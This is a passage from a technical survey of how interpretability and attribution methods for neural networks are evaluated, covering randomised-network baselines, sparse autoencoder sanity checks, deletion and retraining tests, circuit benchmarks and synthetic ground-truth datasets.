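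The design of EfficientDet-D0 explains part of this. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so on this network guided backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient, which had passed in 2018. The scores are subjective and come from 15 detections, but this explanation doesn't depend on them. A method passes or fails on a particular network and task, and a user can't assume the result will carry over to another.

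### A significance test with randomised networks

Comparing pictures works for heatmaps, but many tools return a score, such as a probe's accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number and some matched by chance.

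The paper includes a similar demonstration with the language model BERT, with its weights randomised. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. At every layer, they looked for correlations between the main directions in which the activations varied and whether the review was positive. Several passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons, and they expected these correlations to disappear with that correction.

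A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Random layers preserve some information about the words in a review, so a probe can still detect that one review contained "awful" and another "wonderful". Beating chance therefore doesn't show that a network learned anything about sentiment, and the probe's accuracy should be compared with results from other random networks instead.

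The proposed test has three steps:

1. Run the explanation method on the trained network and record its score.
2. Randomise the network B times, and run the same method on each version.
3. Count the randomised networks that score at least as well as the trained one, and compute

p = (1 + number scoring at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 99 randomised networks score at least as well as the trained one, p = (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. The added 1 counts the trained network. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it would have a 5% chance of being in the top five. The smallest possible p with B randomised networks is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to make a p below 0.05 possible. An analyst who tests every layer of a network still has to correct for the number of layers.

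The researchers tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks for each. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat random guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on randomised versions at any layer, although the gap widened in later layers. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, were significantly better on the trained BERT than on randomised versions only in the middle layers.

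The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the learned word embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each word in the model, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. By the final layers, the trained model did clearly better than the randomised ones, so it had learned something about geography beyond its embeddings. But if the researchers had compared it only with chance, they would have credited its layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

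Randomising the whole network tests whether training mattered at all. If the trained embeddings are kept and only the later layers are randomised, the test shows whether training those layers added anything. A layer that fails this second test may still contain the information, as the researchers say of parts of speech, many of which a probe can read directly from the embeddings.

### Explanations that fit equally well

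A low p-value rules out only one kind of mistake. The salmon paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the random seed, the sample of data or the settings, or the analyst forgot a correction.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, as a straight line would fit the bank's rule badly around the income ceiling.
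- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations and reports that the network computes sentiment.

Ordinary statistical care reduces estimation error, and comparisons with randomised networks reveal many mismatches. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper treats as the deepest of the four problems.

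Its example is a network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher looking for the circuit behind this behaviour switches off B, finds that the output is still always right, and concludes that the circuit is A. Another switches off A and concludes that it is B. Both circuits reproduce the output perfectly, and so does the circuit with both nodes. Neither more data nor a preference for the smallest circuit helps to choose between A and B, because the two nodes are interchangeable.

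A different experiment settles it. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to be 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. In a large network, backup paths may become active only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which experiments will distinguish the candidate circuits. For such cases, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

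Even an engineer who only wants a useful explanation has reason to care which one is true. Someone who relied on the circuit with only A would wrongly expect that disabling A disables the behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Researchers have run the most extensive tests of this kind on sparse autoencoders, which learn tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. Researchers therefore show a language model some passages that activate a feature, ask it to describe the feature, and score the description by how well it predicts where else the feature is active. A high score is supposed to mean the feature is interpretable.

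In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they used the trained model, the model before training, and versions with random weights that had the same mean and spread as the trained weights. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, even when a word repeated.

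The study scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The control scored near chance, but the random models scored close to the trained one. They also came close on measures of how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. The gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew.

Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models did differ on one measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens (words or pieces of words). In random models, features tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature active only on the word "nature" is very easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity almost perfectly. Such a feature therefore gets a high score on the usual measure, even though it requires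 no learning by the language model.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders took up this point in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter blamed the scoring method and was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse. Another noted that all three random-network features shown in the paper's appendix were single-token features. Commenters also pointed out that Anthropic researchers had already run the control in 2023, on a one-layer model. When the model's weights were random, the researchers also found many single-token features, but the rest fired on seemingly arbitrary sets of contexts that they could not interpret. They concluded that training creates richer structure.

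The two sides disagree less than the discussion suggests. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders miss what a trained model has learned, and their token measure supports the defenders. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. But under this defence, the defenders can no longer use the average interpretability score as evidence, and researchers routinely use that score to decide whether one autoencoder is better than another.

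### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model as trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Before that, they tested whether autoencoders could find features that were already known. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time, with some features occurring often and others rarely. They then trained four popular autoencoder designs on these activations, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once.

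All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, normally a fairly good reconstruction. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations reasonably well without finding the true features. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike those in real networks, but TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

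For the tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues mainly used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones. They trained three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so only the encoder learns.
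- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).
- The frozen encoder has random weights that never change, so the autoencoder learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

If the standard scores measured whether an autoencoder had found meaningful features, fully trained autoencoders should score much higher than the random versions. In the paper's main comparison, the random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Probing measures how well a single feature predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. Editing measures whether changing some features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French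 as the language spoken there.

These headline figures come from different restricted versions. The detailed results for the BatchTopK design show that no version matched full training on everything:

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

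Korznikov and colleagues also tested for significance across two designs and three combinations of model and layer. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. They trained each version only three times, so the tests may have missed small but real differences in the remaining comparisons.

The editing score also makes results look better than they are, because an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. The score averages one mark for changing the intended fact, where such an edit gets no credit, and one for leaving other facts alone, where it gets full credit. In the tests on another model, Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 with full training. The frozen decoder's 0.55 on Gemma is therefore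 barely better than doing nothing, while full training's 0.72 is a real improvement.

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but it is also the least random. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can still align the decoder with useful directions far better than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature, but partial alignment may be enough for editing. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

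None of this justifies relying on the interpretability score, on which the soft-frozen version came within 0.03 of full training, or on single-feature probing, on which completely random directions did nearly as well. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new design, repeating the training where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

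Autoencoders with similar scores may also contain different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Training on 5 million tokens gave reconstruction and probing scores close to those from 500 million. But for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched features learned from 500 million, and only 29% of those learned from 50 million did.

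The share rises with more data, so part of the mismatch is estimation error. Non-identifiability may explain some of the rest. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features will eventually agree under certain conditions, including that only one set of features fits best. They also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. A researcher who labels a feature "deception" in one autoencoder therefore can't assume that another will have it.

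### Why a pass is not enough

Beating a random baseline is necessary, but not sufficient, to show that an explanation reflects what a network learned. It is necessary only if the correct explanation for the trained network would differ from the one for the random network. To see why it is not sufficient, consider a program that seeds a random number generator with a network's weights and colours the pixels with the output. Its heatmaps would explain nothing, but it would pass both of the 2018 tests because the heatmaps would change completely whenever someone randomised a layer or retrained the network on shuffled labels.

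## Tests that remove the parts marked as important

If an explanation marks part of an input as important, removing that part should change the output more than removing a random part of the same size. A heatmap made of random numbers would probably fail this simple test, although it can pass the 2018 tests with randomised networks. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, call removal the most widely used approach to testing explanations. It doesn't require a correct explanation for comparison, but most of its problems come from needing a way to remove part of the input.

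### Deletion curves

In the deletion test, the experimenter ranks the pixels or words of an input by attribution, removes them from the top of the list downwards, and records the output after each step. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 of showing a dog, and the experimenter greys out three patches one by one. If the attribution found the patches that matter, the probability should fall faster than it does with patches in random order:

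| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Mean area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ranked order | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| In random order | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The last column is the area under the curve, which summarises the whole run in one number, where lower is better. The experimenter calculates it by averaging each pair of neighbouring values and then averaging the results. The ranked order gives (0.75 + 0.45 + 0.20) / 3 ≈ 0.47, and the random order gives (0.875 + 0.80 + 0.675) / 3 ≈ 0.78.

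The insertion test runs in the opposite direction. The experimenter starts from a blank picture, or from a blurred copy as in *FRInGe* (2026), and restores the pixels in order of importance. Here a larger area is better.

Other scores remove everything in one step. If f(x) is the output for the input x, and r is the part marked as important, then

necessity score = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency score = f(r alone) − f(x)

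Higher is better for both scores. For the dog, the necessity score is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. If the three patches alone gave a probability of 0.85, the sufficiency score would be −0.05, a small loss. An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", the word "superb" may be enough for a positive verdict, but removing it changes little because "wonderful" is still there.

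*ERASER* (2019) established these scores for language. It is a collection of text datasets in which people marked the words that justify each answer. It calls necessity "comprehensiveness" and gives sufficiency the opposite sign. Other papers call the two scores "fidelity", but disagree about which is "fidelity plus" and which is "fidelity minus". Both scores also depend on how many words the experimenter removes. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that this makes results from different datasets impossible to compare, so researchers often average the scores over several different numbers of removed words.

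### Damaged inputs

When a network is trained on ordinary photographs, its training data contains no dogs with grey squares on them. Its confidence may drop on such a picture because the squares hide the dog's face, or merely because the picture is unlike anything it was trained on. This mismatch, called distribution shift, can make a worthless explanation look good.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph from the standard ImageNet collection with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from about 77% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

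The result also depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the removed part. The bank's applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 30 and a score of 20. Replacing the income with 0 lowers the score to −30 and makes income look vital, while replacing it with a typical income of 55 leaves the score at 20 and makes income look irrelevant.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with fill-ins that included black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill-in. The researchers prove that this happens even for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the weight times the feature's value, which favours methods that multiply the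 gradient by the input. If random noise is added instead, the change depends only on the weight and the noise, which favours the plain gradient. A researcher could therefore make a preferred method rank first by choosing a suitable fill-in.

Rankings in the insertion test were much more stable, but for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score built up while the pictures were still far from normal, so the test favoured methods that made them look normal again in the fewest steps.

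One precaution is to remove only a small part of the image. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels. Another is to fill the gap with something realistic, for example by having a second network generate a plausible background. Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing fill-ins they tried both removed the information and kept the picture close to normal. They propose a fill-in tailored to the network being tested, an artificial image that produces activations near zero in the network's second-to-last layer. It improved the trade-off between these two goals, but every network needs its own version, which makes scores harder to compare across networks.

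Choices other than the fill-in also affect the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists two: patch size, and whether the experimenter tracks the probability of the predicted class or the true class.

### Fill-ins for text

Text has the same problem, because deleting words leaves fragments that nobody would write. Some researchers replace words instead, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes as common practice. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) also uses "soft" scores, which are computed by blanking out part of the list of numbers that represents each word. The word's attribution determines how much is blanked out.

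*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measures how much the test result depends on how the unmarked words are removed. In its example, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty text, and an attribution marks "gorgeous" and "seductive" as important. Deleting all the other words leaves a score of 0.72, so the marked words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. Replacing the other words with words from unrelated texts leaves 0.61, or 39% of the signal. The marked words beat 92% of 50 random sets of the same size when the other words are deleted, but only 68% when they are replaced.

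They repeated this for seven language models, four tasks and two attribution methods. One method used attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words. Switching from deletion to replacement moved the result for attention across the threshold for positive evidence (beating 55% of random sets) in 5 of 28 cases. The widest gap came from a Llama model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Its attention scores beat 86% of random sets with deletion and 43% with replacement. On long film reviews, though, most models did better with replacement than with deletion.

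With deletion, the words marked as important did worse than random words in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method, although in most of those 18 they still beat 40% to 50% of the random sets. A raw necessity score would not have shown this, because removing almost any words lowers the output. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both kinds of removal and trusting them more when they agree. The two could still share a flaw, but the check takes minutes and doesn't change the model.

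### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues dealt with distribution shift by retraining the network. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
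4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better attribution. The new network has seen grey pixels throughout its training, so any fall should come from the missing information.

The researchers tested 18 versions of attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and trained five copies on each altered dataset to average out chance. They also ran a reverse test that kept the marked pixels and removed the rest. The two tests required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks.

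Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than randomly chosen pixels, on all three collections and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did not beat random pixels either. The clear exceptions were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

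Part of the failure may come from how the test ranks negative scores. Squaring the basic methods' scores, without averaging over noisy copies, made the methods perform slightly better than a random ranking. Squaring changes a ranking only by moving strongly negative scores towards the top, so the basic methods probably did worse without it because pixels that counted against the class ranked as the least important.

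### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network they test is not the one that the attributions explain. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason. Suppose the bank's records contain income and savings, which rise and fall together, and its model uses only income. A correct explanation marks income as important. But if someone removes income and retrains the model, the new model can predict almost as well from savings, so the correct explanation fails the test.

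The toy example that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining has the same ambiguity. Only 4 of its 16 features carry information about the label, and they ranked the other 12 first, which they regard as the worst possible order. Removing those 12 quickly ruined the accuracy of a fixed model, while retrained models stayed accurate until the informative features were removed too. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining made a bad ranking look good. But all 16 features contain the same noise, so the fixed model could use the uninformative ones to cancel it, like the suppressor variables that Haufe and colleagues describe. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that this model relied on those features, while retraining measured whether the remaining features were enough to predict the label.

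Retraining can also leak information. If an explanation marks the exact outline of a bird, the grey hole has the shape of the bird, and a new network can learn to recognise the species from that shape. Rong and colleagues discovered this and proposed a variant called ROAD, which makes the filled holes less conspicuous.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias in both versions. They blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. This is probably because blurring leads to connected regions being removed. Scattered gaps do little harm because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, but a large hole can hide a whole object. Networks retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the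 pixels removed were 71% accurate, compared with 28% when the same area was removed as a single random rectangle.

This makes ROAR's positive results less convincing too. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Some of the first two methods' lead over random pixel removal may therefore come from the shape of the removed regions, so removing random rectangles would be a stricter baseline.

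Zheng and colleagues propose a compromise that needs less computation. They train a copy of the network a little further, only once, on inputs with random parts missing, so that it gets used to gaps. Because the gaps don't depend on any explanation, the copy cannot learn to infer labels from an explanation's outline. To test an explanation, they remove a random selection of the parts it marks, but never more than the copy saw missing in training. The idea of removing a random selection comes from work on graph models. With a limit of 10% and a picture of 1,000 patches, they would remove at most 100 patches at a time, even if the explanation marked 400.

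To check the score, they corrupted an explanation method's output by increasing amounts, so they knew the correct order of the results. Their score recovered this order better than earlier scores did on images, time series and text. Ordinary fidelity sometimes ranked a completely random explanation above one that matched the known answer. But the adapted copy is still a different network from the original, and Basu and Chakraborty rightly argue that an auditor should test the model people actually use.

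### Optimising for the score

Deletion and insertion curves are still used routinely. *SVD-Fusion CAM*, a November 2026 paper on a new heatmap method, reports both and warns that they rely on kinds of input the model was not trained on. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches for the attribution with the best areas under the insertion and deletion curves. A method built this way should do best on these tests, so its scores are weak evidence of anything beyond them.

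Model developers can exploit the scores as well. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) takes its title from the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. If a model's confidence on the whole text is c, its necessity score can be at most c and its sufficiency score at most 1 − c, so their sum cannot exceed 1. A model reaches this maximum if its confidence is 1 when it receives only the marked words and 0 when it receives only the rest. The paper's method raises both scores this way while leaving the predictions and explanations for whole texts unchanged, so users, who submit only whole texts, would not notice.

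Even without manipulation, the curves measure only the network's outputs. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that they do not constrain what the network computes internally, and that the network may process an altered picture differently from the original. To explain that computation, researchers need to intervene on the network's internal parts.

### Testing circuits in language models

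*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that look inside language models. It has one track for circuits and one for features. The four main tasks are working out who receives an object in a sentence with two names, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The benchmark uses four public language models with up to 8 billion parameters and one model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

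To test a circuit, the experimenter keeps the connections in it and replaces everything else with the activations that the model produces for a different input, such as the same sentence with the names changed. The model really does produce these activations, which reduces distribution shift, although it may never produce that particular mixture. The score is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

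where m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer for the other input, and "nothing" means that the experimenter has replaced every part. If m is 3 for the full model, −1 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3/4 = 0.75.

Faithfulness depends on how much of the model a circuit includes, so Mueller and colleagues plot it for circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the connections. They report the area under the curve, which measures how well a method finds parts that help the model get the right answer. This area can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out harmful parts may do better than the full model. They also report the area between the curve and 1, which measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is best.

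Random circuits had a distance of about 0.7 on every task. The best method overall uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, averaging them over several steps as Integrated Gradients does. Its distance was at most 0.04 on the task with names and at most 0.22 on the others. Measuring the effect by replacing the connections one at a time did not always work better. That method is slow, so the researchers had to run it on fewer examples, and removing many connections together may also have a different effect from removing each separately.

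Circuits found by swapping in activations from the other input scored better than circuits found with averaged activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the scoring uses the same kind of swap. The choice of replacement therefore affects the ranking, as it does for images. A good curve also doesn't guarantee that the circuit is right. On the model with the known circuit, the best method overall separated true connections from false ones with a score of 0.71 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), while a simpler method with averaged activations scored 0.78.

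### Testing features by intervention

The feature track tests whether certain features represent a particular concept. The researcher first writes a simple procedure that the model might follow. For 17 + 25, the procedure includes carrying a 1. The researcher then runs the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and copies only the features that supposedly hold the carry into the run on 17 + 25. If they do hold it, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such trials in which the model gives the predicted answer.

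These are some of the results for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers. The question about continents comes from an existing test on facts about cities:

| Concept | Supervised search | Neurons | Sparse-autoencoder features | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (science questions) | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Carried 1 in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

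The supervised method, distributed alignment search, did best overall. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised, because it learns directions in the activations by training on the same kind of trial used to score it. They treat it as a target for methods that learn features without supervision.

"Neurons" here are the individual numbers in the activations. The researchers trained a filter to select the neurons that best matched each concept, and did the same with sparse-autoencoder features. Averaged over layers, the autoencoder features scored lower than the neurons in all 16 comparisons. The autoencoders were ready-made. The test covers only concepts the researchers had chosen in advance, so it does not show whether autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of.

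All the methods did poorly on the carried 1, and on the Gemma model they did no better than chance. The models may add without carrying, in which case there was nothing to find, or they may store the carry in a form that none of the methods could detect. We can't tell which from the scores.

### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the connection scores from four methods. For GPT-2 on the task with names, this gave an area under the curve of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the benchmark's overall winner and 2.30 for replacing connections one at a time.

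Another team recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose scores switched between positive and negative. Together with a better procedure for choosing connections, this beat the benchmark's winner on area under the curve in seven of nine cases. But in one of those seven, Llama-3.1 on the multiple-choice questions, the distance from the full model's behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.45. The best method therefore depended on whether the goal was to find helpful parts or to reproduce the model.

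Only one team entered the feature track, with two non-linear versions of the supervised search. On Llama-3.1, these raised the score for a city's country from 58% to 70%. The version the team tried on the carried 1 brought no improvement. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method of this kind can learn to compute a concept itself, and so appear to find it in a model that doesn't contain it. Training the same method on a network with random weights would help show how much of the gain comes from the method rather than the model.

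## Tests on models with a known answer

The results for the carried 1 were hard to judge because nobody knew how the language models add. Researchers can remove this kind of doubt by building a model themselves. If it works the way they intended, they know the correct explanation before they run the method.

### Ways to build a known answer

The most common approach is to design the training data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a collection of pictures with circles, squares and triangles placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The known answer is the shape's pixels, but the researchers can only assume that a network trained on these pictures uses those pixels.

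The assumption can easily fail. Suppose a bank invents applicants whose loans go bad whenever their debt exceeds their income, and gives each applicant savings equal to their income. A network trained on these records could compare debt with savings and never use income. An explanation that credited savings would correctly describe the network, but the bank would mark it wrong because its own rule uses income.

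Planting a shortcut in the data limits which features a network can use. If an experimenter shuffles the labels of a set of photographs and then stamps a small mark on every photograph in one class, a network can beat chance on new photographs only by using the mark. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified real datasets so that they knew which features a network had to use. They found faults in saliency maps, attention scores and rationales (extracts that a model selects as the basis for its answer).

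The experimenter can also check whether the network learned the shortcut. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a team that creates image collections in which two objects tend to appear together, then uses separate images to verify that a model relies on the wrong one. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) used trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network give a wrong answer. One trigger, a smiley emoji, made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. The organisers accept that real faults may not resemble trojans and call the test a basic sanity check. The experimenter knows less when an object merely appears more often in one training set than in another. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) uses such data only to compare how much the object matters to two networks.

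Researchers can be most certain which features matter when they control the model. *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the network with a formula that outputs the share of an object's pixels that are visible. There is no doubt which pixels matter to this formula, but it has no internal layers, so it cannot test methods that read them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) used models that add up separate contributions, which can be read from the model's structure. They found that an explanation can be accurate overall and still credit the wrong features.

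In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) tested explanation methods on a real task for which they knew part of the correct explanation. Their network has one part that selects words from a review and another that predicts the reviewer's opinion from those words alone. The unselected words can still affect the prediction by influencing which words are selected. For example, the network might select "very" only when "good" follows it, so that "very" stands for both words. To exclude such cases, the researchers fed the selected words back in and kept only the reviews for which the network selected all of them again. On these reviews, LIME and SHAP sometimes ranked a word with no influence above one that clearly mattered, and in some cases a method ranked a word with no influence first.

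### What counts as the correct answer

As with the bank's rule, we may know a model completely and still not know which explanation of it is correct. Camburu and colleagues imagine a program that gives a review 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". A review with both words gets 0.7. One correct explanation is that "nice" alone decided the score. Shapley values instead credit "nice" with 0.4 and "good" with 0.3, because "good" would have mattered without "nice".

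In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish known answers about the data from known answers about the model. For answers about the model, they build on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial pictures of birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. They measure a part's importance by how much the model's output falls when they remove it. This necessity score avoids the usual distribution shift because the training pictures include birds with missing parts. It also works for an inaccurate model because it measures what the model does.

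The measurement still depends on one definition of importance. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower a feature by one small step and record the change in the model's output. With steps of a thousand dollars, the correct answer for the bank's applicant would be 0 for income and −1 for debt. The gradient returns those values, while Integrated Gradients' +30 for income would count as an error.

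### Linear data with suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, defined their known answer by the data. They created 100 datasets of 1,000 tiny images, each 8 by 8 pixels, using the recipe

image = λ₁ × signal × label + λ₂ × distractor × random number + λ₃ × noise

The label is −1 or 1, and each of the three λs sets the strength of one component. The signal has one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The distractor has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength varies at random from image to image. A good linear model uses the upper right corner to cancel the distractor in the upper left, so the upper right pixels are suppressor variables. The known answer contains only the signal's pixels.

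The researchers scored each method by the probability that it ranks a pixel in the known answer above one outside it, where 0.5 is chance. When the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect predictions, LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values still scored about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer according to each unit's contribution. The Pattern method and its relatives for neural networks scored close to 1.

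Pattern's success is less impressive than it looks. The known answer consists of pixels associated with the label, and Pattern measures how each pixel varies with the output of a model that predicts the label almost perfectly, so the method and the test use the same definition of importance. The maps that the neural-network versions produced for single images also looked much like the average map for the whole dataset, even when the image barely resembled that average map, so a user would learn little from them about what was special about one image.

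### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved on to problems that a linear model cannot solve. Their pictures contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, in the form of a T or an L. The benchmark has one linear problem and three non-linear ones:

- **Linear:** the picture has a T near the upper left corner or an L near the lower right, and the network must tell which.
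- **Multiplicative:** the shapes have the same positions, but they scale the background instead of being added to it.
- **Moving shapes:** the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- **XOR:** every picture contains both shapes, and the class depends on whether they change the brightness in the same direction or in opposite directions.

Each problem has three versions, one each with a background of independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, so pixels outside a shape can act as suppressors. The researchers made 40,000 pictures for each version and tested 16 explanation methods on up to three kinds of model. They compared the methods with four baselines that ignore the model: two edge-detection filters, random numbers and the picture itself.

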